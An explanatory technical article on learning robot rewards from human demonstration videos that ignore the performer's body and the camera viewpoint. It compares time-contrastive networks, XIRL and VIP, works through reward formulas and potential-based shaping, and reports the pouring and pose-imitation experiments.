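# Robot rewards learned from human videos that ignore who performs the task and where it is filmed

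## Why a reward learned from human video should ignore the body and the camera

A robot can learn a task by trial and error if something scores its attempts. Engineers often cannot write a scoring rule by hand, so for about a decade researchers have tried to derive one from videos of people doing the same task. But the person has hands while the robot may have a two-fingered gripper, and the cameras filming them are in different places. The score therefore has to depend on what happens to the objects, not on who moves them or where the camera is. A common approach is to train an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, so that images of the same stage of the task get similar numbers whatever the body or viewpoint. The robot then earns reward for bringing the numbers for its own camera image close to those for the person's demonstration.

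Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues tried this on a real robot with a pouring task in *Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017). They gave a seven-jointed arm a cup of orange beads and a single video of a person pouring liquid. They trained the encoder on about an hour of footage: roughly 20 minutes of people pouring, 20 minutes of people handling cups and bottles in other ways (moving them, tipping them over), and 20 minutes of robot arms manipulating cups. After each attempt they weighed the beads in the receiving container, but only to check the result. The arm's reward came entirely from comparing its camera images with the human video.

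### Rewards, and why the robot cannot copy the video

In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot observes its surroundings at each time step t, acts, and receives a number r_t, the reward. Training adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that picks an action from an observation, to maximize the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is the sum of γ^t · r_t, with γ between 0 and 1.

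A scale under the container could supply the reward r_t for pouring, but it reads zero through all the early attempts, when every bead lands on the table, and a robot that gets zero every time has no information about how to improve. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general weakness of a reward based only on final success. A more useful score tracks task progress, which is how much of the task the robot has completed at a given moment. Progress differs from elapsed time, because a robot makes none while it holds the cup still and loses what it had if it knocks over a half-full container. A single picture doesn't always show progress, since a half-full container may be filling or may have just lost half its contents. The paper therefore treats progress as a hidden quantity that depends on what has happened so far.

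Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell described it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the input as a set of trajectories (s_0, a_0), (s_1, a_1), … of states and actions, and the output as the reward function that best explains them. This is useful for robotics because a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. A slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless even when the goal stays the same. However, the data never determine a unique reward. Arora and Doshi note that even a reward of zero everywhere explains any demonstration, because it makes every behaviour equally good.

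Methods that learn rewards from human video share the aim of inverse RL, but most don't infer the reward that the demonstrator was acting on. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, class the pouring method as "reward engineering" because its designers choose the form of the reward, here a distance between images, and use the demonstration to fill it in. The resulting reward is an estimate that may differ from the demonstrator's, even if the method has "inverse reinforcement learning" in its name.

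Behavioural cloning trains a robot to do what the person does, using supervised learning on pairs of observation and action. This is a simpler idea than learning a reward by inverse RL. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares the two using the example of a driver crossing a city. Cloning reproduces the driver's right turn at a particular junction, while inverse RL looks for the reward that explains the whole route. But cloning needs the action in each pair, which video doesn't record. As Wang, Wu and colleagues point out in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation in the Era of Embodied Intelligence* (2026), human video contains no robot commands, and pictures alone cannot fully determine the forces and contacts that a movement requires.

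Much current work estimates the hand's motion from video and converts it into robot motion, but this is difficult when the robot's body differs from the human's. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand is likely to scoop up all five at once, whereas a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time, so no step in its motion corresponds to the hand holding five pens. *Robot See, Robot Do* (Zakka and Zeng, 2022), a later account of the same work, calls such action-by-action matching surprisingly difficult and sometimes impossible. Grasping seems to be the hardest part. *Imitating What Works* (2026) finds human video well suited to teaching the motion after the grasp, but not the grasp itself when the gripper does not resemble a hand.

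Roboticists call this mismatch the embodiment gap, where embodiment means the body that performs the task. Zakka and colleagues use the term narrowly, for the difference between the human demonstrator and the robot hardware. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) use it broadly, for everything that stands between a reusable model or dataset and its execution on a particular robot, including calibration, contact and recovery from errors. A reward that ignores the body addresses the narrow gap. It specifies the desired result, and the robot uses RL to find actions that suit its own gripper. The broad gap remains. Domae and colleagues observe that an analysis of invariance across bodies does not show whether a system can make contact with an object or recover after a failure.

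### Why comparing pixels does not work

The most direct score would compare the robot's camera image with the human's, pixel by pixel, and reward a small difference. Squared pixel distance adds up the differences over the whole frame, weighting every pixel equally. Suppose, for illustration, that the arm fills 8% of the picture and the inside of the receiving container 0.5%, and that pixels in both regions change by similar amounts. Replacing the hand with a gripper then adds sixteen times as much distance as filling the container. Moving the camera is worse because it shifts every edge in the picture, including the table's. A robot rewarded this way would gain more by making its arm look human than by filling the container.

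Pixel distance performs badly even when both images show the same body. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) tracked it along a successful run in which a simulated agent reached the exact goal position after four seconds and stayed there. Until the agent was near the goal, the distance fluctuated around a constant level, so it could not guide the agent there. Even at the goal, it never fell to zero because the images never matched exactly. *Imitation from Observation* (Liu, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) makes the more general point that roughly matching pixel intensities does not mean the robot is doing roughly the right thing, unless the match is almost perfect.

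On a rope-handling task, however, *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) found pixel distance a reasonably good measure, though its own learned objective left the rope about half as far from the goal (a median of 0.27 against 0.54). According to the paper, the pixel result would probably not hold in the real world, because the same measure had already done poorly on real images with unfamiliar objects. The paper also tested an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. Distances between its compressed images gave a median of 0.59, no better than raw pixels. Reconstruction requires the network to keep whatever fills the picture, including the arm and background. So compressing images is not enough to produce a better measure, and a good deal depends on what the network had to learn in order to compress them.

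### What invariance means

The encoder φ maps an image x to an embedding φ(x), which is a list of d numbers. Sermanet et al. and Zakka et al. both use d = 32. We compare two images x and x′ by the straight-line distance between their embeddings, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

The encoder is invariant to a chosen factor if

φ(x) = φ(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in that factor.

An embedding that ignores the camera is the same for two photographs of the same instant of a pour, one taken from the left and one from the right. An embedding that ignores the body is the same whether a hand or a gripper has half filled the container, if everything else in the two pictures is the same.

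An encoder can satisfy this definition and still be useless. If φ gives the same 32 numbers for every image, it is invariant to the camera and the body, but also to whether there is anything in the container. The reward is then constant, and the robot learns nothing, as with the all-zero reward. Every workable training method therefore has to keep the embeddings of some pairs of images close together and those of others apart. Exact equality is also unattainable with real cameras. An opaque cup can hide the liquid from one camera, and no encoder can recover from that camera's image what only the other image shows. In practice, a change of camera or body should move the embedding much less than a real step in the task does.

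The body is harder to ignore than the camera. Liu and colleagues model each image as depending on the underlying state of the scene and on a "context", which includes the viewpoint and the background. They assume that the robot's context comes from the same distribution as the contexts of the demonstrations. This is reasonable for cameras, because if the videos are filmed from many positions, the robot's camera is just one more position. The assumption fails for bodies, because no video of people contains a gripper, and Liu and colleagues explicitly do not address that case. The lack of robot bodies in human videos also explains why the pouring footage includes 20 minutes of robot arms. Those clips did not have to show successful pouring, but Sermanet and colleagues found them important for the encoder to capture what human and robot pouring have in common.

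The phrase "differ only in that factor" also limits the definition to situations that both performers pass through. With the five pens, no two frames from the middle of the task differ only in the body, because the hand is holding five pens and the gripper one. Zakka and Zeng rely on there being some shared situations, for instance when the pens are in the cup or when none remain on the table. When two bodies share few of them, "the same stage of the task" has no obvious meaning, and the training method needs its own rule for which frames count as equal.

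### Who decides what counts as noise

A video of someone pouring shows the state of the objects, such as where the cup is, how far it tilts, and how much is in the container. It also shows the body acting on them and the manner of execution, which is how the person reaches the result, including the speed, path, grip, and care taken not to splash. Some aspects of execution, most clearly grip force, aren't visible. The visible information is mixed together in the same pixels, and nothing in the footage marks which parts matter for the task.

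The designer decides what the reward should ignore, mainly by choosing which images the encoder must represent similarly. In the pouring task, Sermanet and colleagues had a person pour liquid and a robot pour beads, and wanted the two to count as the same achievement. In another experiment in the same paper, they had a robot imitate human poses. Whether the body was human or mechanical was still irrelevant, but the whole task was now to match its posture, so when the person crouched, the robot had to lower its torso. Both experiments used the same basic training method, but they differed in the footage and in how the researchers used the embedding.

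A reward can't easily ignore the body without also ignoring how the task is done. To be fair to a robot gripper, the reward has to accept pens carried one at a time, so it can't require the order and path of the human demonstration. This doesn't matter for pens, but it is a real loss when the demonstration was meant to teach the robot to work carefully. A reward can also miss how the task is done because it scores one image at a time. Torabi and colleagues describe two agents circling a ring at the same speed, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. Both pass through the same states equally often, so any reward that scores each state separately gives them the same total.

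### Three routes to invariance

Researchers have tried three ways to train an encoder that ignores the body and the camera. The first is to film the same moment with two cameras and train the encoder to give both images nearly the same embedding, as in time-contrastive networks. The second, used in XIRL, is to take videos of different performers doing the same task and train the encoder so that their frames line up stage by stage. The third is to train on a large and varied set of everyday human videos, as with the general-purpose encoders R3M and VIP, and hope that the result transfers to a robot.

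Only training on simultaneous views and aligning performers build invariance into the training objective, the first for the camera and the second for the body. Training on simultaneous views penalizes the encoder when a change of camera moves the embedding, but not when a change of body does. For invariance to the body, as Zakka and colleagues note, this method relies implicitly on different bodies sharing one encoder. Aligning performers compares the bodies directly. Training on varied human video penalizes neither kind of change, so any invariance the encoder has is a by-product that researchers can detect only by testing.

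Anyone who plans to build or trust such a reward needs to know whether its score rises and falls with task progress when a new body attempts the task, and what the score misses. These questions matter more than the method used to learn the reward.

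## Three ways to compute a reward from an embedding

An encoder gives distances between images. To turn these into a reward, the designer must choose what to compare the robot's current image with and how to convert that comparison into a number at every time step. Time-contrastive networks, XIRL and VIP use different formulas for this, each of which can be computed with any encoder. When Zakka and colleagues tested a time-contrastive encoder against their own, they used their own reward formula for both, so the experiment compares only the encoders. They considered the original time-contrastive formula unsuitable for agents with different bodies.

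### The formulas

The pouring robot of Sermanet and colleagues earned a tracking reward, which compares each of its camera images with the frame at the same time step of one human video. Let v_t be the embedding of frame t of the video and w_t the embedding of the robot's image at step t. The reward is

R(v_t, w_t) = −α · ‖w_t − v_t‖² − β · √(ε + ‖w_t − v_t‖²).

The weights α and β are positive numbers that the researchers chose by trial. The small constant ε appears as γ in the paper, but it is not a discount factor. Both terms fall as the two embeddings move apart. The squared term's slope is 2α times the distance, so it is large when the robot is far from the demonstration and almost vanishes when it is close. The square-root term's slope stays near β until the distance is tiny. With α = β = 1, the squared term's slope is 6 at a distance of 3 and 0.2 at a distance of 0.1, while the square-root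 term's slope is about 1 at both. So the squared term drives the large corrections early in training, and the square-root term drives the fine-tuning at the end. The constant ε smooths the sharp corner that the square-root term would otherwise have at zero distance. The robot's total reward is the undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps.

XIRL throws away the sequence and keeps only where it ended. Its goal-distance reward for a state s is

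r(s) = −(1/κ) · ‖φ(s) − g‖².

Here φ(s) is the embedding of the current image, and g is the goal embedding, the mean embedding of the last frames of all the demonstration videos. Zakka and colleagues set the scale κ to the average distance between a demonstration's first frame and g. Dividing by this constant keeps the rewards in a range that RL algorithms handle well, without changing which behaviour scores best.

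VIP, short for Value-Implicit Pre-training, rewards change instead of position. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, start from the negative distance between a camera image o and a goal image g,

S(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖,

and pay the robot the difference between the next image and the current one:

R(o_t, o_{t+1}) = S(o_{t+1}) − S(o_t).

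This distance-reduction reward is positive when the robot has moved closer to the goal and negative when it has moved away. It uses the unsquared distance.

### A careful run and a hasty run

Suppose the embedding is a single number, with the goal at 0 and the robot starting at 10. A person's demonstration passes through 7, 4 and 1. It doesn't have to end at 0, because the goal embedding can be an average over many demonstrations. In a careful run, the robot copies the demonstration step for step. In a hasty run, it jumps to 4, then to 1, and stays there.

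| Total reward | Careful run (7, 4, 1) | Hasty run (4, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking, α = 1, β = 0 | 0 | −18 |
| Goal distance, κ = 10 | −6.6 | −1.8 |
| Distance reduction, no discount | 9 | 9 |
| Distance reduction, discount 0.9 | 8.13 | 8.70 |

Under tracking, the hasty run is off by 3 at each of the first two steps and loses 9 each time. Under goal distance, the careful run loses (49 + 16 + 1)/10 and the hasty run loses (16 + 1 + 1)/10. Distance reduction gives the careful run 3 + 3 + 3 and the hasty run 6 + 3 + 0. With a discount of 0.9, these rewards become 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and 6 + 2.7 + 0.

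The ranking of the two runs therefore depends on the formula. Tracking puts the careful run first, goal distance puts the hasty run well ahead, and distance reduction either ties them or gives the hasty run a small lead. Tracking measures resemblance to one recording rather than care, so if the person had hurried, the hasty run would score 0 and the careful one −18. If the hasty robot splashed along the way, that would affect these totals only if the splash changed the embedding.

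### Why the path drops out

The tie at 9 is no accident of the numbers. Write d_t for the distance to the goal at step t, so that each distance-reduction reward is d_t − d_{t+1}. Without a discount, the total over T steps is

(d_0 − d_1) + (d_1 − d_2) + … + (d_{T−1} − d_T) = d_0 − d_T.

Every distance between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once in the sum, so it cancels. Runs from the same starting point share d_0, so their totals differ only in the final distance. Ma and colleagues rely on this in simulation, where a planner proposes 32 sequences of actions at a time, each 12 steps long. Summing the rewards of a sequence is equivalent to scoring it by its last image alone.

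A discount spoils the cancellation slightly. The first reward contains −d_1 and the second contains +γ·d_1, so a cost of (1 − γ)·d_1 remains. Doing this for every step gives

d_0 − (1 − γ)·(d_1 + γ·d_2 + … + γ^{T−2}·d_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}·d_T.

For the careful run, this is 10 − 0.1·(7 + 3.6) − 0.81 = 8.13. Each intermediate distance now lowers the total a little, so the hasty run scores slightly higher.

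The learning algorithm must also add up the rewards for the path not to matter. On their real robot, Ma and colleagues used reward-weighted regression, a variant of behavioural cloning in which the robot copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high rewards. A step with reward R gets a weight of exp(τ·R), where τ was 0.1 for most tasks. With the numbers above, the hasty run's three steps would get weights of 1.82, 1.35 and 1, and the careful run's steps 1.35 each. The robot would learn more from the hasty jump than from any careful step, even though both runs earn the same undiscounted total.

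### Potential-based shaping

The VIP paper gives a second way to read its reward. Adding and subtracting γ·S(o_{t+1}) splits it into

S(o_{t+1}) − S(o_t) = (1 − γ)·S(o_{t+1}) + [γ·S(o_{t+1}) − S(o_t)].

The first part is a distance reward much like XIRL's, but unsquared and scaled down. The bracketed part is a shaping term, which is extra reward that a designer adds to guide the learner but that isn't part of the goal itself.

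Shaping is risky if the designer picks the extra reward freely. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a simulated bicycle that had to reach a goal. The agent receives −1 for each step and 100 for arriving, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip, without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) saw something similar in their experiments for *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They at first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away, and it drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

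The remedy is to make retreat cost what advance earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can safely add any term of the form

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. A policy that is optimal with the added term is optimal without it, and the other way round. The proof that Klassen presents is short. Adding F lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so whichever action was best remains best. Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary: apart from rescaling the reward by a positive linear transformation, any other change can make a poor policy look optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

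VIP's bracket has exactly this form, with Φ = S. In the example, at a discount of 0.9, the shaping terms add 9.27 to both runs because they have the same start, end and length. The scaled distance terms contribute −1.14 to the careful run and −0.57 to the hasty one, which accounts for the whole gap of 0.57 between their totals. Setting negative rewards to zero, perhaps to steady the training, removes the protection that shaping gives and recreates the bicycle's problem. The robot could then move back and forth between distances 4 and 1 and collect 3 on every approach.

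The theorem is particularly useful when the body changes. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, stress that potential shaping preserves the set of optimal policies under any transition dynamics, that is, whatever effect each action has on the world. A gripper's actions affect the pens differently from a hand's, but the shaping term does not distort the aim for either.

Shaping can change how quickly the robot learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial value estimates come from the potential. The shaping term therefore works like a first guess about which states are promising. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared potential-based with ordinary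 shaping on a humanoid robot. They found that the potential-based terms gave only a marginal benefit in learning speed but were much more tolerant of changes in scale. That tolerance would be useful with embeddings, whose units are arbitrary, but the result may not carry over from walking to handling objects.

VIP's use of the theorem has two limits. First, the theorem guarantees the same optimal policies as a reward for embedding distance, which need not be the optimal policies for the task. If the encoder places a spilled cup close to a full one, shaping preserves that error. Second, the theorem assumes that the process runs indefinitely or, without a discount, ends in a state with potential zero. A robot's episode usually stops after a fixed number of steps, wherever the robot is. At γ = 1, the distance part of VIP's split disappears and only shaping remains. If the final potential were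 zero, as the theorem requires, every run from the same start would earn the same total, and the robot could not learn from the reward. The useful signal, −d_T, exists only because the episode stops with the potential still at S(o_T).

### Whose body appears in the goal image

Tracking requires a complete demonstration, while the other two formulas require only a picture of the result. A picture is easier to obtain, but it can't specify every task. Stirring a cup of coffee leaves the scene looking much as it did before, so the distance starts close to zero and there is little to reduce. A static image cannot fully express tasks with required intermediate steps, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, but a tracked video contains those steps.

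The three methods also differ in whose body the reference shows, which determines how invariant the encoder must be to changes of body. Sermanet and colleagues' robot followed a video of a human hand, so the encoder had to ignore all the differences between the hand and the robot's arm. XIRL averages the final frames of every body in its training videos. When Zakka and colleagues test it on a body left out of those videos, none of the averaged frames shows the body that is learning.

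VIP's encoder learned from human video, but its goals came from robot demonstrations. In the simulated kitchen, the goal image was the last frame of one demonstration. On the real robot, Ma and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the last frames of all the demonstrations for the task, 20 of them in three of the four tasks. They state that they tested only goal images from the robot's own domain. Their results are therefore evidence about whether an encoder trained on human video can measure a robot's distance from a goal reached by a robot. They didn't test whether it can measure the distance to a goal shown in a photograph of what a person achieved, which a reward built from human video alone requires.

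A goal image from the robot's own camera, if one is available, is probably the safer choice, since it removes most of the difference in body and viewpoint. But someone has to set up the finished scene in front of that camera, by guiding the arm through the task or by arranging the objects by hand. If the arm is in the picture, its final pose also becomes part of the target, to the extent that the encoder represents it. A robot that fills the container and then withdraws its arm could score lower than one that spills some beads but leaves its arm in the pose shown in the goal image. Photographing the scene without the arm avoids this, but the encoder must then ignore the arm, because the robot will be in view while it works.

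Averaging the embeddings of several goal images helps when the demonstrations end similarly, because accidental details such as the exact position of the cup partly cancel out. Averaging can fail when a task has two acceptable results. If half the demonstrations end at −2 and half at +2, the mean goal is 0. Every successful result is therefore at distance 2 from the goal, while an unfinished state at 0 gets a perfect score. The designer could avoid this by measuring the distance to the nearest of several goals.

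### Pace, order and lingering

Tracking requires the robot to match the demonstrator's timing. A robot that copies the demonstration perfectly but starts one step late passes through 10, 7 and 4 while the video passes through 7, 4 and 1. It is off by 3 at every step and gets −27, which is worse than the hasty run. Different bodies rarely move at the same pace. Zakka and colleagues filmed nine hands and tools moving five pens into one cup and then into another, which took a bare hand 10.8 seconds on average and a quick-grip clamp 38.1. Stretching the video to the robot's duration would correct a uniform slowdown, but a clumsy gripper loses most of its time grasping and hardly any carrying.

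The order of sub-tasks causes a similar problem. Suppose a person lays a fork and then a knife. The embedding has one coordinate for each item, which changes from 1 to 0 when the item is in place. Halfway through, the person is at (0, 1), while a robot that starts with the knife is at (1, 0). Both are at distance 1 from the goal, so the two goal-based formulas treat them alike. A tracking reward subtracts the squared distance between them, which is 2, even though the robot has also done half the work. Zakka and colleagues object to the time index because speeds differ and the order of sub-tasks can be ambiguous. Their formula still depends on the encoder placing different half-finished tables equally far from the finished one.

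A goal-distance reward still depends on time, because it penalizes the robot for every step spent away from the goal. Zakka and colleagues gave their fastest simulated agent, a long stick, episodes of 50 steps and the other agents 100, so total rewards are not comparable between the two groups. If episodes can end early, the robot can also reduce its penalty by failing quickly. With κ = 10, a robot that hovers at distance 10 for three steps loses 30, but it loses only 10 if it knocks the cup off the table at the first step and the episode stops there. A fixed episode length removes the incentive to end the episode early.

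The formulas differ again once the robot is near the goal. Under goal distance, a robot that stays at distance 1 loses 0.1 of reward per step. If the distance is squared, moving from 10 to 9 improves the reward by 1.9 per step, but moving from 1 to 0 improves it by only 0.1. The robot then has little reason to finish, even if that last unit separates a cup on the shelf from a cup balanced on its edge. Distance reduction gives the same reward for every unit of progress but none for holding still, whether at the goal or far from it. Without a discount, the robot can wait as long as it likes, provided that it arrives before the episode ends. Under tracking, the robot should linger exactly when the person did.

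A robot may also reach the goal and lose it again. Suppose it jumps to 1, knocks the object back to 8 and then recovers to 1. Goal distance gives −(1 + 64 + 1)/10 = −6.6, and distance reduction without a discount gives 9, both the same as for the careful run. With a discount of 0.9, distance reduction gives 8.37, which is higher than the careful run's 8.13. Only tracking clearly penalizes the fumble, with a score of −52.

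A straight-line distance between embeddings is the same in both directions, so using it assumes, as Ma and colleagues point out, that getting from the current state to the goal is as easy as getting back. This is harmless if the object is a pen that the robot can pick up again, but more of a problem for pouring. Ma and colleagues saw no harm from the assumption in their own tasks, but they suggest replacing the distance with one that can differ by direction. For a cup of beads, such a distance could be short from upright to tipped over and very long from tipped over to upright and full.

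## Training on synchronised views to ignore the camera

Every reward formula needs an encoder whose distances stay steady when the camera moves. The time-contrastive network (TCN) of Sermanet and colleagues learns such an encoder from pairs of images taken at the same moment by different cameras. The two images differ only because of the cameras, so nobody has to label the footage.

### One triplet at a time

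In the pouring footage, one smartphone recorded the view of the person pouring, while a second moved freely around the scene. An off-the-shelf app synchronised the two recordings. The moving phone's footage varied in distance, background and blur, and sometimes cut off part of the scene.

Training uses three frames at a time. The anchor a is a frame from one phone, and the positive p is the other phone's frame from the same instant. The negative n comes from a nearby moment in the same sequence, and it often looks much more like the anchor than the positive does. The triplet loss is

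L = max(0, ‖φ(a) − φ(p)‖² − ‖φ(a) − φ(n)‖² + m),

where the margin m is 0.2. Suppose the squared distance from the anchor is 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative. The positive is already closer, but only by 0.1, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. Training adjusts the encoder to shrink the distance to the positive and stretch the distance to the negative. Once they reach, say, 0.45 and 0.65, the loss is zero and this triplet no longer affects the encoder.

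The margin penalises an encoder that gives every image the same numbers, because that encoder has a loss of 0.2 on every triplet. An encoder that responds only to the camera's position does worse. If the anchor and the negative come from the same phone, the distance between them is about 0, and with the positive at a squared distance of 1, the loss is 1.2. An encoder that responds to how full the cup is can reach zero loss if the level changes enough between the two moments and is visible from both phones.

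The encoder can lower the loss just as well by encoding anything else that changes over time in both phones' pictures, such as a shadow moving across the table. Because training picks negatives by time, the loss also penalizes the encoder for giving similar embeddings to two moments when the person is holding the cup still. The encoder therefore learns to separate moments in time, which is not quite the same as separating stages of the task.

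### What the loss leaves free

Most video comes from a single camera, so Sermanet and colleagues also trained a single-view variant. Its positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor in the same video, and its negative is at least 0.4 seconds away. This version no longer penalizes sensitivity to viewpoint. Suppose the encoder uses one of its 32 numbers to record where the camera is. That number is nearly the same for all three frames of a single-view triplet, so it adds almost nothing to either distance and doesn't affect the loss. With two phones, the anchor and the positive come from different cameras, so the number differs between them and raises the loss.

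Even with two phones, the loss does not force the encoder to ignore the body, just as the single-view variant does not force it to ignore the camera. The negative always came from the same sequence as the positive, so the three frames in a triplet all show a hand or all show a gripper. If one number in the embedding records which it is, that number is the same in all three frames and has no effect on the distances between them. That alone might be tolerable, but the encoder could also give a half-full cup beside a gripper the same embedding as a quarter-full cup beside a hand, and no triplet would penalize the mismatch.

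The robot clips allowed the encoder to represent grippers and hands similarly but did not require it to. Sermanet and colleagues call the matching between bodies and objects somewhat surprising. They hypothesise that images of different things align by themselves when the things share some function and appearance. They give no figures for an encoder trained without the robot clips.

### What the encoder picked up from pouring videos

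Before using a robot, Sermanet and colleagues tested the method on videos of people pouring. They trained on 133 sequences filmed with two phones, each about five seconds long and together about 11 minutes, and tested on 30 others. Some training cups were opaque, but all the test cups were clear so that the images showed how full they were.

The alignment test measured whether the encoder could match stages across videos. A person marked four events in each test video: the hand touching the container, the liquid starting to flow, the liquid stopping, and the hand letting go. For each frame of one video, the researchers found the frame with the nearest embedding in another video and measured how far it was from the position implied by the marked events. They also checked how well nearest neighbours agreed on five attributes of the scene.

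| Error (%) | Alignment | Hand touches container | Within pouring distance | Container angle | Liquid flowing | Recipient has liquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random frame | 28.1 | 49.9 | 48.9 | 74.5 | 49.2 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet features | 29.8 | 47.4 | 45.2 | 71.8 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Shuffle-and-learn | 22.8 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 28.0 |
| Single-view TCN, triplet | 25.8 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 41.2 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
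| Multi-view TCN, triplet | 18.8 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 34.8 | 22.7 | 31.5 |
| Multi-view TCN, lifted | 18.0 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 27.7 |

The ImageNet features come from a network trained to classify photographs. The TCN started from the same kind of network, so its advantage over those features comes from the extra training on video. Shuffle-and-learn trains a network to predict whether frames are in the right order. The "lifted" version of the TCN replaces the triplet loss with one that compares many pairs of frames at once.

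Multi-view training helped most with the hand and the container. Its triplet version did no better than simpler methods on the liquid. Its error on whether the recipient contained liquid was 31.5%, against 28.0% for shuffle-and-learn, and the single-view TCN was slightly more accurate on whether liquid was flowing. This is a weakness in a pouring reward, since the task is to get liquid into the recipient.

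The opaque training cups could explain it, since they can hide the liquid level from one of the phones. The loss still penalizes any distance between the two embeddings, which the encoder can reduce by leaving the level out. Sermanet and colleagues did not test this explanation. The lifted version, trained on the same footage, had lower errors on both liquid attributes, so the form of the loss also matters.

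For these results, the researchers kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on validation videos, which requires no labels. Choosing by accuracy on a small labelled set instead lowered the triplet TCN's average attribute error only from 21.4% to 20.3%. Shuffle-and-learn benefited more from the labels, with its error falling from 27.0% to 23.2%. So people training a TCN can choose a version without labelling attributes and lose little accuracy.

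### Pouring with a real arm

For the robot test, Sermanet and colleagues used an encoder trained on the hour of mixed human and robot footage. The arm tracked one third-person video of a human and made 10 attempts, or roll-outs, before each policy update. The receiving container could end up with at most 189 grams of beads.

In early iterations, the arm missed the container and spilled many of the beads. With the multi-view encoder, it poured consistently well after about 10 iterations, or 100 attempts, and by the end it usually got most of the beads into the container. The result is an average over four runs, two with each of two random seeds. With a different human video, the arm took 20 iterations. It failed to learn the task with ImageNet features, shuffle-and-learn or the single-view TCN.

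The single-view TCN is the most informative comparison because it trained on the same footage and differed only in how training paired the frames. Shuffle-and-learn failed even though it had been better at recognizing liquid in the recipient, so recognizing the result was evidently not enough when the demonstration and the robot's images came from such different viewpoints. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that this task needs correspondences between views.

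This is good evidence for the encoder, but it doesn't test the reward alone, because the learning algorithm also received the embedding as part of the robot's state, along with its joint angles and velocities, and used it to predict the effects of actions. A poor encoder could therefore harm both the reward and these predictions. For every encoder, the researchers also gave the robot a hint that didn't come from the video. They made the arm explore more with its wrist at the start, because the wrist contributes most to pouring.

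A simulated task, moving plates between two dish racks, also took 10 iterations of 10 roll-outs. The arm learned to reach for a plate, then to grasp and lift it, and finally to carry it across. The demonstrator used virtual reality to control a free-floating gripper, which differed much less from the robot's arm than a human hand does. The viewpoints still differed, since the demonstration was a third-person video and the robot's camera was mounted on its arm.

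### Keeping posture

In their pose-imitation experiment, Sermanet and colleagues applied the same loss to footage of people and robots in different poses. Three smartphones on tripods, placed at 0°, 60° and 120°, recorded about two hours of people and three hours of a Fetch robot moving at random.

The researchers then added a small decoder that predicts eight of the robot's joint positions from the embedding. They could train it on pictures of the robot alone, because the robot's sensors measure its joint positions. Given a picture of a person, the decoder outputs joint positions for the robot to copy. This works only if the encoder produces similar embeddings for people and robots in corresponding poses. For comparison, they also collected 40 minutes of people imitating known robot poses, which supplied labelled images of humans.

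| Training signal | Joint error (% of joint range) |
|---|---|
| Random possible joint positions | 42.4 |
| Robot images | 38.8 |
| Labelled human images | 33.4 |
| Labelled human images and robot images | 33.0 |
| Time-contrastive loss and robot images | 32.1 |
| Time-contrastive loss and labelled human images | 29.7 |
| All three | 29.5 |

Adding the time-contrastive loss to the robot images reduced the error from 38.8% to 32.1%, slightly lower than the error with labelled human images. These figures are rough because people imitate the same robot pose differently and no human body can match it exactly. Still, the loss clearly preserved information about posture, which matters for tasks that depend on how a movement is performed.

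Without labelled human images, the error for one joint, the shoulder pan, was worse than random. A model that had learned nothing about the joint would probably do better, since always guessing the middle of its range would normally beat random guesses. A systematic mismatch, such as swapping left and right between the person and the robot, would better explain the error, though Sermanet and colleagues do not identify the cause. Adding labelled human images largely corrected it. The triplet loss does not determine which human movement corresponds to which robot movement, so mistakes of this kind are to be expected.

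The pose study also tested the network trained with all three signals on images from three unfamiliar angles, 30°, 90° and 150°. Its error rose but stayed below that of the network trained only on labelled human images. The same happened when the camera moved to about half its usual distance. Sermanet and colleagues call the network "somewhat robust", which seems fair, since only 150° was outside the range of the training cameras.

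They also acknowledged two limits. Synchronised footage is much scarcer than ordinary video, especially on the internet, though they expected robots with stereo cameras to record more of it. They trained a separate network for each task, and although one encoder could in principle serve many tasks, they thought it might need far more data.

### How current rewards cope with a moved camera

Sensitivity to the camera remains a problem. Most recent tests concern rewards trained on robot video, often with a written instruction, so they show the effect of changing the camera but not of changing the camera and switching from a human to a robot together. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of successful runs to measure how much four learned rewards changed when only the picture changed.

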